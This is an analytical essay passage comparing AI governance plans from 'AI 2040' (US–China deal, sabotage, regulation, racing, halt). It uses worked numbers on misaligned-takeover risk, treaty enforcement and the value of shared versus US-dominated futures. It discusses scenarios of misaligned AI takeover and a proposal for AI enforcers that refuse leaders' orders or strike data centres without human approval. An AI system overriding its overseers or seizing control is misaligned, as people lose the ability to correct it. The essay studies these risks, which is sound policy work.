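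China would have another reason to hesitate. Under Plan A, it has more than half as much computing power as the US. Both countries also keep older chips in storage, safe from destruction, where the US has a ten-to-one advantage. Destroying everything else would return China to that ten-to-one disadvantage, and the US might already have copied its new AI to a safe place.

Kokotajlo replies that carrying out the threat should hurt the countries that make it, so that nobody uses it over an ordinary trade dispute. If other countries were terrified of what the US was doing, they would accept that harm. If they didn't, they had probably concluded that the danger was modest. He grants that an American president might doubt the threat and go ahead anyway, and that the other countries could misjudge the danger, but he thinks this would be safer than having no deal.

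His reply works better for slow dangers than for fast ones. A government that needed a week to decide whether to destroy most of its own economy would be too late to stop an explosion that took a day. Evidence of cheating might also be ambiguous. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but recognizing a dangerous training run might take experts, who could disagree about what they saw.

Davidson would rather limit chips and let software improve slowly, so that a country that left the deal would have to build new data centres before it could race at full speed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested something similar for Plan S, which would shut development down, and also proposed cutting the number of chip factories. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's version reasonable, but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that plentiful computing power would let companies use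 AI designs that are less efficient but easier to understand.

### Disputes and collusion

The critic who imagined China triggering the mutual destruction on purpose also thinks Plan A is incomplete. It describes in detail how each country could cripple the other's economy, but it has no procedure for settling disagreements before that point. In the scenario, countries stop a risky kind of training if a majority objects, with votes weighted by bargaining power. The critic asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". World Trade Organization members, by contrast, agreed in advance on how to judge their disputes. The critic suspects that Plan A's lack of a procedure is no accident, because any tiebreaker acceptable to Washington would be unacceptable to Beijing.

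One author replied that the team had argued about how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author also thought that even public research and mutual destruction alone would improve on the present. Kokotajlo expects governments to handle most disputes with tariffs, threats and other ordinary diplomacy, and hopes that formal procedures will develop later. That may be realistic, but governments would have to accept the danger before they knew the procedures. Friedman would instead begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, and would include outside arbitration and notice periods for withdrawal. His version would be easier to sign, but might not slow anyone down in time.

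Another objection is that the governments that carried out Plan A could keep the parts that restrained each other and drop the parts that protected everyone else. For example, the plan limits the storage of people's conversations with AI, but neither government would lose anything if both ignored this rule. A commenter argued that every plan of this sort has a similar version in which the people in charge also take all the power, and that they would always prefer that version.

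The authors answer that power would be more concentrated under the plans that involve racing, and that several governments, some of them democratic, would be far better than one global dictator. This is a fair defence of Plan A against its rivals, but it doesn't remove the danger. In one of the team's war games, researchers aligned AI successfully, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Europe tried to stop them and apparently failed.

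That world would be shared, and perhaps stable, but much worse than the one in the running example. If the two rulers took half each and both halves were worth as much as Chinese rule, the total would be 0.3 and r would fall from 0.875 to 0.6. Giving other countries some control over the machines would make such a bargain harder. Canada and Mongolia would gain real power by hosting data centres that they could shut down, and Kokotajlo regards this as a large concession to them. But more countries would complicate enforcement. Davidson points out that if Europe caught up, the US might have to rely on China to destroy European data centres within China's reach.

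### What arms control suggests

Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that even during the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear war, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and limit chemical and biological ones. Enemies can make such agreements, but they have a mixed record of keeping them.

The worst failures involved secrecy. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union built a huge secret germ weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors to find it. NIPP, an American nuclear strategy think tank, also cites Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. It warns that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it sped up, and that limits on weapon numbers don't suit a general-purpose technology like AI. Plan A partly avoids this last problem by counting chips.

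Inspections made it harder to violate nuclear agreements secretly, but they didn't stop countries from leaving. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. New START expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted little more than two years before a new American president abandoned it. Friedman's central criticism of Plan A is that monitoring can show whether a country is complying but cannot give it a reason to continue. The US would hold at least two presidential elections between 2029 and 2040, and the winner of any of them might want to leave.

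Leaving the agreement would also matter more than it did in the nuclear case. When New START expired, the US and Russia had about as many warheads as the day before, and each could still destroy the other. If Plan A broke down in 2039, either the US or China might reach ASI within days.

### The talks of 2026

The two governments are far from any such agreement. In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US China relations in the next 5 years* notes that this surprised specialists, because Beijing had long avoided serious discussion of its nuclear forces.

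Before talks in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the US and China to share their fears of losing control of AI and to begin discussing how to slow its development. It did not expect a treaty. After a summit that month, the US announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but neither round of talks settled how fast either country may develop AI, who may inspect whose data centres, or how to divide what ASI produces.

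The incident channel at least gives the two countries a way to explain an accident before it turns into a crisis. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons is harder to rely on, because neither side can easily verify it. An officer can approve an AI's recommendation in a second without thinking about it.

### Could AI enforce the treaty?

AI might solve the commitment problem by taking away the winner's ability to cheat. Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human first. This would make the threat much more believable, because nobody could back out of carrying it out. But a false alarm could destroy most of the world economy, and a country that hacked the system could use it as a weapon.

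Scott Alexander describes a broader version in Astral Codex Ten. Around 2040, once researchers were confident that AI was aligned, governments would give it the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers. Presidents and party leaders would still make policy, but if one of them ordered an unprovoked nuclear attack, the AI would refuse. In the two-period example, American leaders might then want to take China's share but be unable to, even if they had little chance of losing the war.

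For this to work, both countries would need to know what the AI enforcer would do. They can read a treaty, but nobody can yet read an AI's goals from the numbers that make it up, or write those goals in by hand. An enforcer that secretly favoured one side would be worse than none, because the other side would have given up its own defences. Public research would help, as would letting each country train and test the enforcer separately.

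Timing is also a problem, because governments need to trust each other's promises in 2029, but trustworthy AI enforcers might not exist until 2040. Plan A would cover the years in between by having each country threaten to destroy the other's machines. The switch from this threat to AI enforcers would be the most dangerous moment, since a country that gave up the threat too early would have no way to hold the other to its promises.

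An enforcer that nobody could overrule would also preserve the treaty's mistakes. If the treaty gave Beijing permanent authority over everyone in its part of space, the AI would defend that authority too. The parties could allow amendments by mutual consent, but rulers who benefited from a bad clause would have little reason to change it.

### What a fragile deal is worth

A deal that fails before ASI never produces a shared future. The risk of such a failure makes aiming for a shared future less valuable, but it doesn't change r, which compares outcomes assuming they have already happened.

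Suppose racing immediately carries a 20 percent chance of takeover, and the US would win four times in five if there is no takeover. In the running example, racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.46, or 0.37. Suppose also that the deal has a 48 percent chance of failing before ASI, and that the chance of takeover is 10 percent if it holds. A successful deal is then worth 0.9 × 0.4375, or 0.39.

If destroying the new data centres returned both countries to where they started, a failed deal would lead to the same race, worth 0.37. Attempting the deal would then be worth 0.38, slightly more than racing at once. If the data centres survived, the race would be faster and closer. Assuming a 40 percent chance of takeover and even odds of an American or Chinese victory, that race would be worth 0.24, and attempting the deal would be worth 0.32. Attempting the deal would then be better than racing at once only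 if the chance of failure was below about 17 percent.

This result depends on how dangerous racing already is. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. The same change would matter much more if the risk started at 10 percent.

A failure after ASI does change r, because the future is then no longer shared. The table uses an assumed 30 percent chance that this happens early enough to affect nearly all the resources in space.

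| What follows the failure | Value | r |
|---|---|---|
| The US takes everything without a war | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Either side wins with equal chances, and a tenth of the resources are lost | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| China takes everything without a war | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| War destroys everything | 0 | 0.61 |

The first row is higher than the original 0.875 because American rule is worth more than sharing in this example. That row is probably too optimistic. A government that broke a treaty to seize the universe would be unlikely to respect its own citizens' rights, so its rule might be worth far less than 0.5. If it were worth 0.1, r would be about 0.67.

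The loss also depends on how long after ASI the treaty broke down. If the parties had already used half the resources in space by then, only the other half would be at stake, and the loss in each bad case would be half as large.

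## Ranking the scenarios, with worked numbers

Whether a deal is better than a race depends on how likely each is to end in a misaligned takeover, and on how good the future would be otherwise. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, has estimated the chance of a takeover under most of the plans. Combining his estimates with the running example gives a ranking and shows how bad Chinese rule would have to be to change it.

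### Lifland's estimates

Lifland published his comparison as a supplement to *AI 2040*, and Hamamoto reproduces the main table. The figures assume the US attempts each plan from early 2029. They are Lifland's median estimates across the ways a government might carry out each plan.

| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China verify each other's slowdown and make AI research public | 72% | 42% |
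| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI to widen its lead, then spends the lead on safety | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows US companies by at least two months, without sabotage | 45% | 25% |
| C | The leading company slows itself by at least a month, without domestic regulation | 40% | 20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1 percent of resources on safety | 25% | 10% |

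Hamamoto doesn't say how Lifland defines a great future. A takeover presumably wouldn't count as one. A comfortable dictatorship probably wouldn't either, because the AI Futures Project says it wants humanity to "reach a flourishing future" as well as avoid catastrophe.

The plans differ most in how much safety work they leave time for. Lifland expects about six years between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over from humans under Plan A, and about one year under Plan D. He estimates that Plan A allows a million researcher-years of safety work and Plan D allows 200. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy, or that no amount of research will solve it, should expect a smaller difference between the plans.

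Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. His co-authors disagree with him and with one another. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70 to 81 percent for Plan A, and from 10 percent (Daniel Kokotajlo) to 55 percent (Ryan Greenblatt) for Plan D. For the version of Plan C in the scenario, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen put that chance at about 30 percent, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at about two-thirds and Greenblatt at about 80 percent.

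Even one person's figures can vary. Lifland's table implies a 60 percent risk under Plan C, ten points more than he gives for the scenario's version of that plan. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent, lower than any of the authors' estimates of takeover alone. A five-point gap, like the one between B and C+, therefore means very little.

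### What Lifland's figures imply about sharing

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives Lifland's implied chance of a great future if humans stay in control: 58 percent under Plan A, 56 percent under C+, 50 percent under B or C, and 40 percent under D. Plan A has the highest figure even though it would give China a fifth of everything, so he doesn't seem to regard sharing as a sacrifice.

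But the plans differ in more than how they divide the universe. In the scenario's version of Plan B, the president controls a single merged AI project and by 2031 faces pressure either to hand power to the AIs or to escalate towards war. Under Plan D, the authors fear that a chief executive or a president could become a dictator. Lifland might believe that sharing the future loses some value, but that Plan A makes up for it by spreading power more widely and leaving more time to think.

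He also classifies each future only as great or not great, although one great future could be twice as good as another. A critic could accept all his odds but think a great shared future is worth only 60 percent as much as a great American one, and would then rate Plan A about equal to B and C+.

### Break-even ratios

Someone who expects the US to rule better than China may want a calculation whose assumptions favor the racing plans. Suppose that without a takeover, B, C+, C and D always produce US dominance and Plan A always produces a lasting shared future. Suppose also that a takeover has zero value. A plan's value is then its chance of avoiding a takeover multiplied by the value of the future that follows.

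Plan A has a 72 percent chance and Plan B a 50 percent chance, so A is better if r, the relative value of sharing, is above the break-even ratio of 50 ÷ 72, or 0.69. The table gives this ratio for each rival to Plan A, and the value of Chinese rule below which the rival is better. American rule is worth 0.5 and other countries' rule 0.45, as before.

| Rival | Break-even r | Value of Chinese rule at break-even, 35/20/45 split | Value of Chinese rule at break-even, even US–China split |
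|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.69 | −0.15 | 0.19 |
| C+ | 0.63 | −0.33 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.56 | −0.50 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.35 | −1.02 | −0.15 |

In the running example r is 0.875, so Plan A beats all four. It is worth 0.72 × 0.4375, or 0.315, compared with 0.25 for B, 0.225 for C+, 0.2 for C and 0.125 for D.

For B to rank above A, the shared future would have to be worth less than 0.347. The American and other countries' parts together contribute 0.3775, so China's fifth would have to subtract at least 0.03. Chinese rule over everything would then have to be worth about −0.15, which is worse than no future at all and lower than many critics of the Chinese government would put it.

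Plan A does much worse under the even split, in which the US and China each take half and other countries get nothing. A then beats B only if Chinese rule is worth more than 0.19. In the example it is worth 0.3, so A still wins, but a moderately pessimistic view of China would change the result. An American negotiator who distrusts Beijing should therefore care a lot about the size of China's share.

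These results also assume that a takeover is worth nothing. If the AIs that took over caused enough suffering to make it worth −0.2, Plan A's lead over Plan B would grow from 0.065 to 0.109. The lead would shrink if they did something fairly good with the universe, and disappear if a takeover were worth about 0.3, the value of Chinese rule in the example. So anyone who thinks a universe run by misaligned AI would be as good as one run by the Chinese Communist Party has little reason to prefer Plan A to Plan B.

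### How the four moral views rank the plans

The earlier tables show the value of American and Chinese rule from four moral points of view, each of which implies its own r. The next table is based on the optimistic forecast for American democracy, the 35/20/45 split, and the assumption that other countries' rule is worth the average of American and Chinese rule.

| View | US rule | Chinese rule | r | Best plan |
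|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort is most of what matters | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.95 | A |
| Comfort and moral progress both matter | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.83 | A |
| Missed moral progress costs nearly everything | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.70 | A, by a hair |
| Both matter, and cruelty could be extreme | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.52 | B |

Someone who cares mainly about comfort gains nearly the whole safety advantage of a deal and gives up almost nothing. For someone who thinks that missing out on moral progress would mean losing nearly everything, A and B are so close that almost any change could reverse their order. For example, an even split between the US and China would lower that person's r to 0.65, and B would rank above A.

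The person who fears extreme cruelty prefers even Plan C to Plan A. They value American rule at only 0.24, so replacing part of it with something worse loses a large fraction of the total. But the enforceable ban on torture would raise their value for Chinese rule to 0.49 and, with nothing else changed, raise r to 0.96, making Plan A best. Such a ban matters more to this person than a few extra percentage points of the galaxies.

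### When takeover is less likely

Lifland's estimates favour Plan A because he thinks the other plans are so dangerous. The next table compares Plan A with Plan C using three authors' estimates. Hamamoto gives only the range of their figures for Plan A, so assigning the lowest, 70 percent, to Kokotajlo and the highest, 81 percent, to Greenblatt is an assumption.

| Estimates | Plan A avoids takeover | Plan C avoids takeover | Break-even r | Value of Chinese rule at break-even |
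|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 70% | 30% | 0.43 | −0.82 |
| Lifland | 72% | 40% | 0.56 | −0.50 |
| Greenblatt | 81% | 80% | 0.99 | 0.58 |

On Greenblatt's figures, Plan A, a deal with China, makes the world only one percentage point safer than Plan C. With r at 0.875, C is worth 0.40 and A is worth 0.35. A would match C only if Chinese rule were worth 0.58, which is more than American rule is worth. Plan A still beats Plan D, because Greenblatt thinks racing at full speed is much more dangerous than using some of the lead for safety.

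People who disagree about takeover therefore also differ in how much reason they have to care what China is like. On Kokotajlo's figures, a reader could give Chinese rule any value in the range the four moral views produce, from 0.74 to slightly below zero, and still choose A over C. On Greenblatt's figures, the choice depends almost entirely on how much worse sharing is than US dominance. If all the plans were equally safe, any r below 1 would count against sharing.

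Greenblatt nevertheless supports Plan A, calling it at least "the best plan anyone's written up" in comments that thezvi collected. He may place a higher value on a shared future than the one used in the running example, or he may worry about American coups, which Plan A's public research would make harder. The comparison is closer with Halstead's estimate of a two-in-three chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan C. That makes Plan C worth 0.33, and Plan A would beat it only if A had at least a 76 percent chance of avoiding a takeover.

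### When racing doesn't produce US dominance

So far the calculations have generously assumed that the US always wins if it avoids a takeover. If rivals sabotage any bid for dominance, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, Plan B could provoke attacks on American projects too. The result might be years of stalemate, followed by a division of power made under threat and without Plan A's inspections.

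China might also win under Plan B. If that is a real risk, a lower opinion of the party makes Plan B look worse as well as sharing, so it doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for Plan B.

| China's chance of winning under Plan B, if no takeover | Value of Chinese rule below which B beats A |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.15 |
| 10% | −0.50 |
| 20% | −1.63 |
| 29% or more | None, A always wins |

Plan A has a 72 percent chance of giving China a fifth of the universe, so China's expected share is about 14 percent. Plan B avoids a takeover half the time. If China won everything in 29 percent of those cases, its expected share would also be about 14 percent, and a worse Chinese government would reduce the value of both plans equally. This assumes that China would rule equally well whether or not it had neighbours. A party with no free society next door would probably rule worse, which is a further reason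 to avoid Plan B.

So a hawk who thinks Chinese rule would be terrible needs to be confident that the US would win. If Plan B gives China even a one in five chance of winning, someone should prefer Plan B to Plan A only if they think Chinese rule would be several times as bad as American rule would be good.

War could also prevent US dominance. Lifland's first column measures the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, so a future in which humans stayed in control but fought a nuclear war would count as a success. If a tenth of Plan B's takeover-free futures ended in a war that destroyed everything, the plan's value would fall from 0.25 to 0.225.

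### Do the estimates already include broken deals?

Plan A needs the same scrutiny, since the deal might collapse. Lifland's 72 percent estimate is for *attempting* the plan, whether it is carried out well or badly, so it probably already includes deals that fail. If so, reducing it for the 48 percent chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired would count the same risk twice.

If the 72 percent covers only deals that hold, the correction is large. Suppose 48 percent of deals break down and lead to a race that is as dangerous as Plan D and that the US always wins if there is no takeover. Attempting Plan A is then worth 0.224, which is about the same as C+ and less than B, so the ranking changes even though the value of Chinese rule stays the same.

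A broken deal could also be more dangerous than Plan D, because of the extra computing power that Forethought warns about. If the resulting race had only a 10 percent chance of avoiding a takeover, attempting Plan A would be worth 0.19, slightly less than Plan C.

Even if Lifland's figure does include broken deals, some of the futures that avoid a takeover won't be shared, because one country will have won the race after a deal broke down. This makes less difference. If a quarter of the futures without a takeover ended in dominance, with the US and China equally likely to win, r would fall only from 0.875 to about 0.86.

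### Which inputs the main positions would change

Supporters of a halt think Plan A is much more dangerous than Lifland does. In thezvi's collection, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says people who use AI to help with alignment will probably settle on wrong answers and build superintelligence anyway. He doubts Plan A would work as written, but he doesn't think attempting it would necessarily be fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, propose an agreement led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research but let people keep using today's safe AI.

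*AI 2040* grants that Plan S might be better than its own Plan A. Its main concern is that even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so", and that the race would resume with less safety research done. The ranking therefore depends on how likely the halt is to last. Suppose that Plan A has a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover. Suppose also that Plan S has a 90 percent chance if the halt lasts until ASI can be built safely, and Plan D's 25 percent chance if it fails. Plan S is then safer than Plan A if the halt has more than about a 72 percent chance of lasting. If Plan A's chance of avoiding a takeover were 40 percent, the halt would need only about a 23 percent chance of lasting.

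A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that governments could make a halt last by destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them, because rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years. One author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be a much bigger threat if nobody else had many. Another commenter put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98 percent if research continued in roughly its present form. For someone that pessimistic, a halt is worth trying even if it will probably fail.

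The value of Chinese rule hardly affects the choice between A and S, because both need China's agreement and neither aims at US dominance. The main disagreements are about how hard alignment is and how long a deal can last.

Other critics think a takeover is unlikely even if companies race. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok expects companies to keep improving alignment because customers want products they can control. If Plan D avoided a takeover 90 percent of the time and Plan A 95 percent, the break-even r would be 0.95, and D would win in the running example by 0.45 to 0.42. The technologist Ramez Naam also doubts that runaway AI is a greater danger than China's oppression of people today, and he thinks Plan A's controls are likely to lead to authoritarianism. If the controls made America less free under a deal, lowering the value of the American part from 0.5 to 0.4, r would fall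 to about 0.81. Plan A would still win with Lifland's risk estimates, so Naam's conclusion depends mostly on his view of takeover risk.

Supporters of an American lead, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, would mainly change the estimates for C and C+, because they expect the US to use its lead to make AI safe. With r at 0.875 and Plan A at 72 percent, a plan that reliably produced US dominance would need to avoid a takeover at least 63 percent of the time to be better than Plan A. They could support that figure by showing that a longer lead would allow a much longer slowdown and that the government would use it that way.

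The blogger thezvi says he is "100% fine with trading away half the lightcone", meaning half of all the resources humanity could ever reach, though many Americans would not be. His view is easy to defend if whoever gets the other half does something worthwhile with it. If the other half were worth nothing, r would be 0.5, and on Lifland's estimates Plan A would beat only Plan D.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, doesn't know whether superintelligence is coming soon. If it isn't, Plan A would reduce growth and freedom for no benefit, and the far future would not be at stake. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make a slowdown more acceptable. This would let people with different forecasts sign the same agreement, although thezvi doubts that anyone would honour it once the warning signs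 appeared.

### The best plan may not be the likeliest

Lifland's estimates describe what would happen if the US attempted each plan, not how likely it is to do so. Five of the authors put the probability of Plan A between 3 and 15 percent, according to Hamamoto, while 80,000 Hours gives a range of 5 to 20 percent. All five consider Plan D the most likely, with estimates from 25 to 50 percent. Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, according to Lawfare.

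Friedman explains why agreement would be hard to reach. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment.

This doesn't change the value of Plan A if it happens, but it matters to someone deciding what to campaign for. In the running example, moving the US from Plan D to Plan A gains 0.19, while moving it from D to C+ gains 0.10. Raising the chance of C+ by two percentage points would therefore do about as much good as raising the chance of A by one. If domestic regulation is much easier to win than a treaty, it may be the better cause even for people who think Plan A is best.

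The two causes may not compete. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that it might be good to start with domestic regulation and then extend it to other countries. In Senate testimony the next month, Kokotajlo recommended cutting the share of computing power that leading laboratories use for AI research from about half to around 10 percent. The US could do this alone, and he expects it to slow China too.

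Plan B is a worse starting point for a later deal. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* argues that countries can move fairly easily from cooperative development to either a race or a halt, but moving from a race to cooperation is much harder because racing destroys trust. If American agents had spent 2029 wrecking Chinese data centres, Beijing would be unlikely to let American inspectors into the remaining ones.
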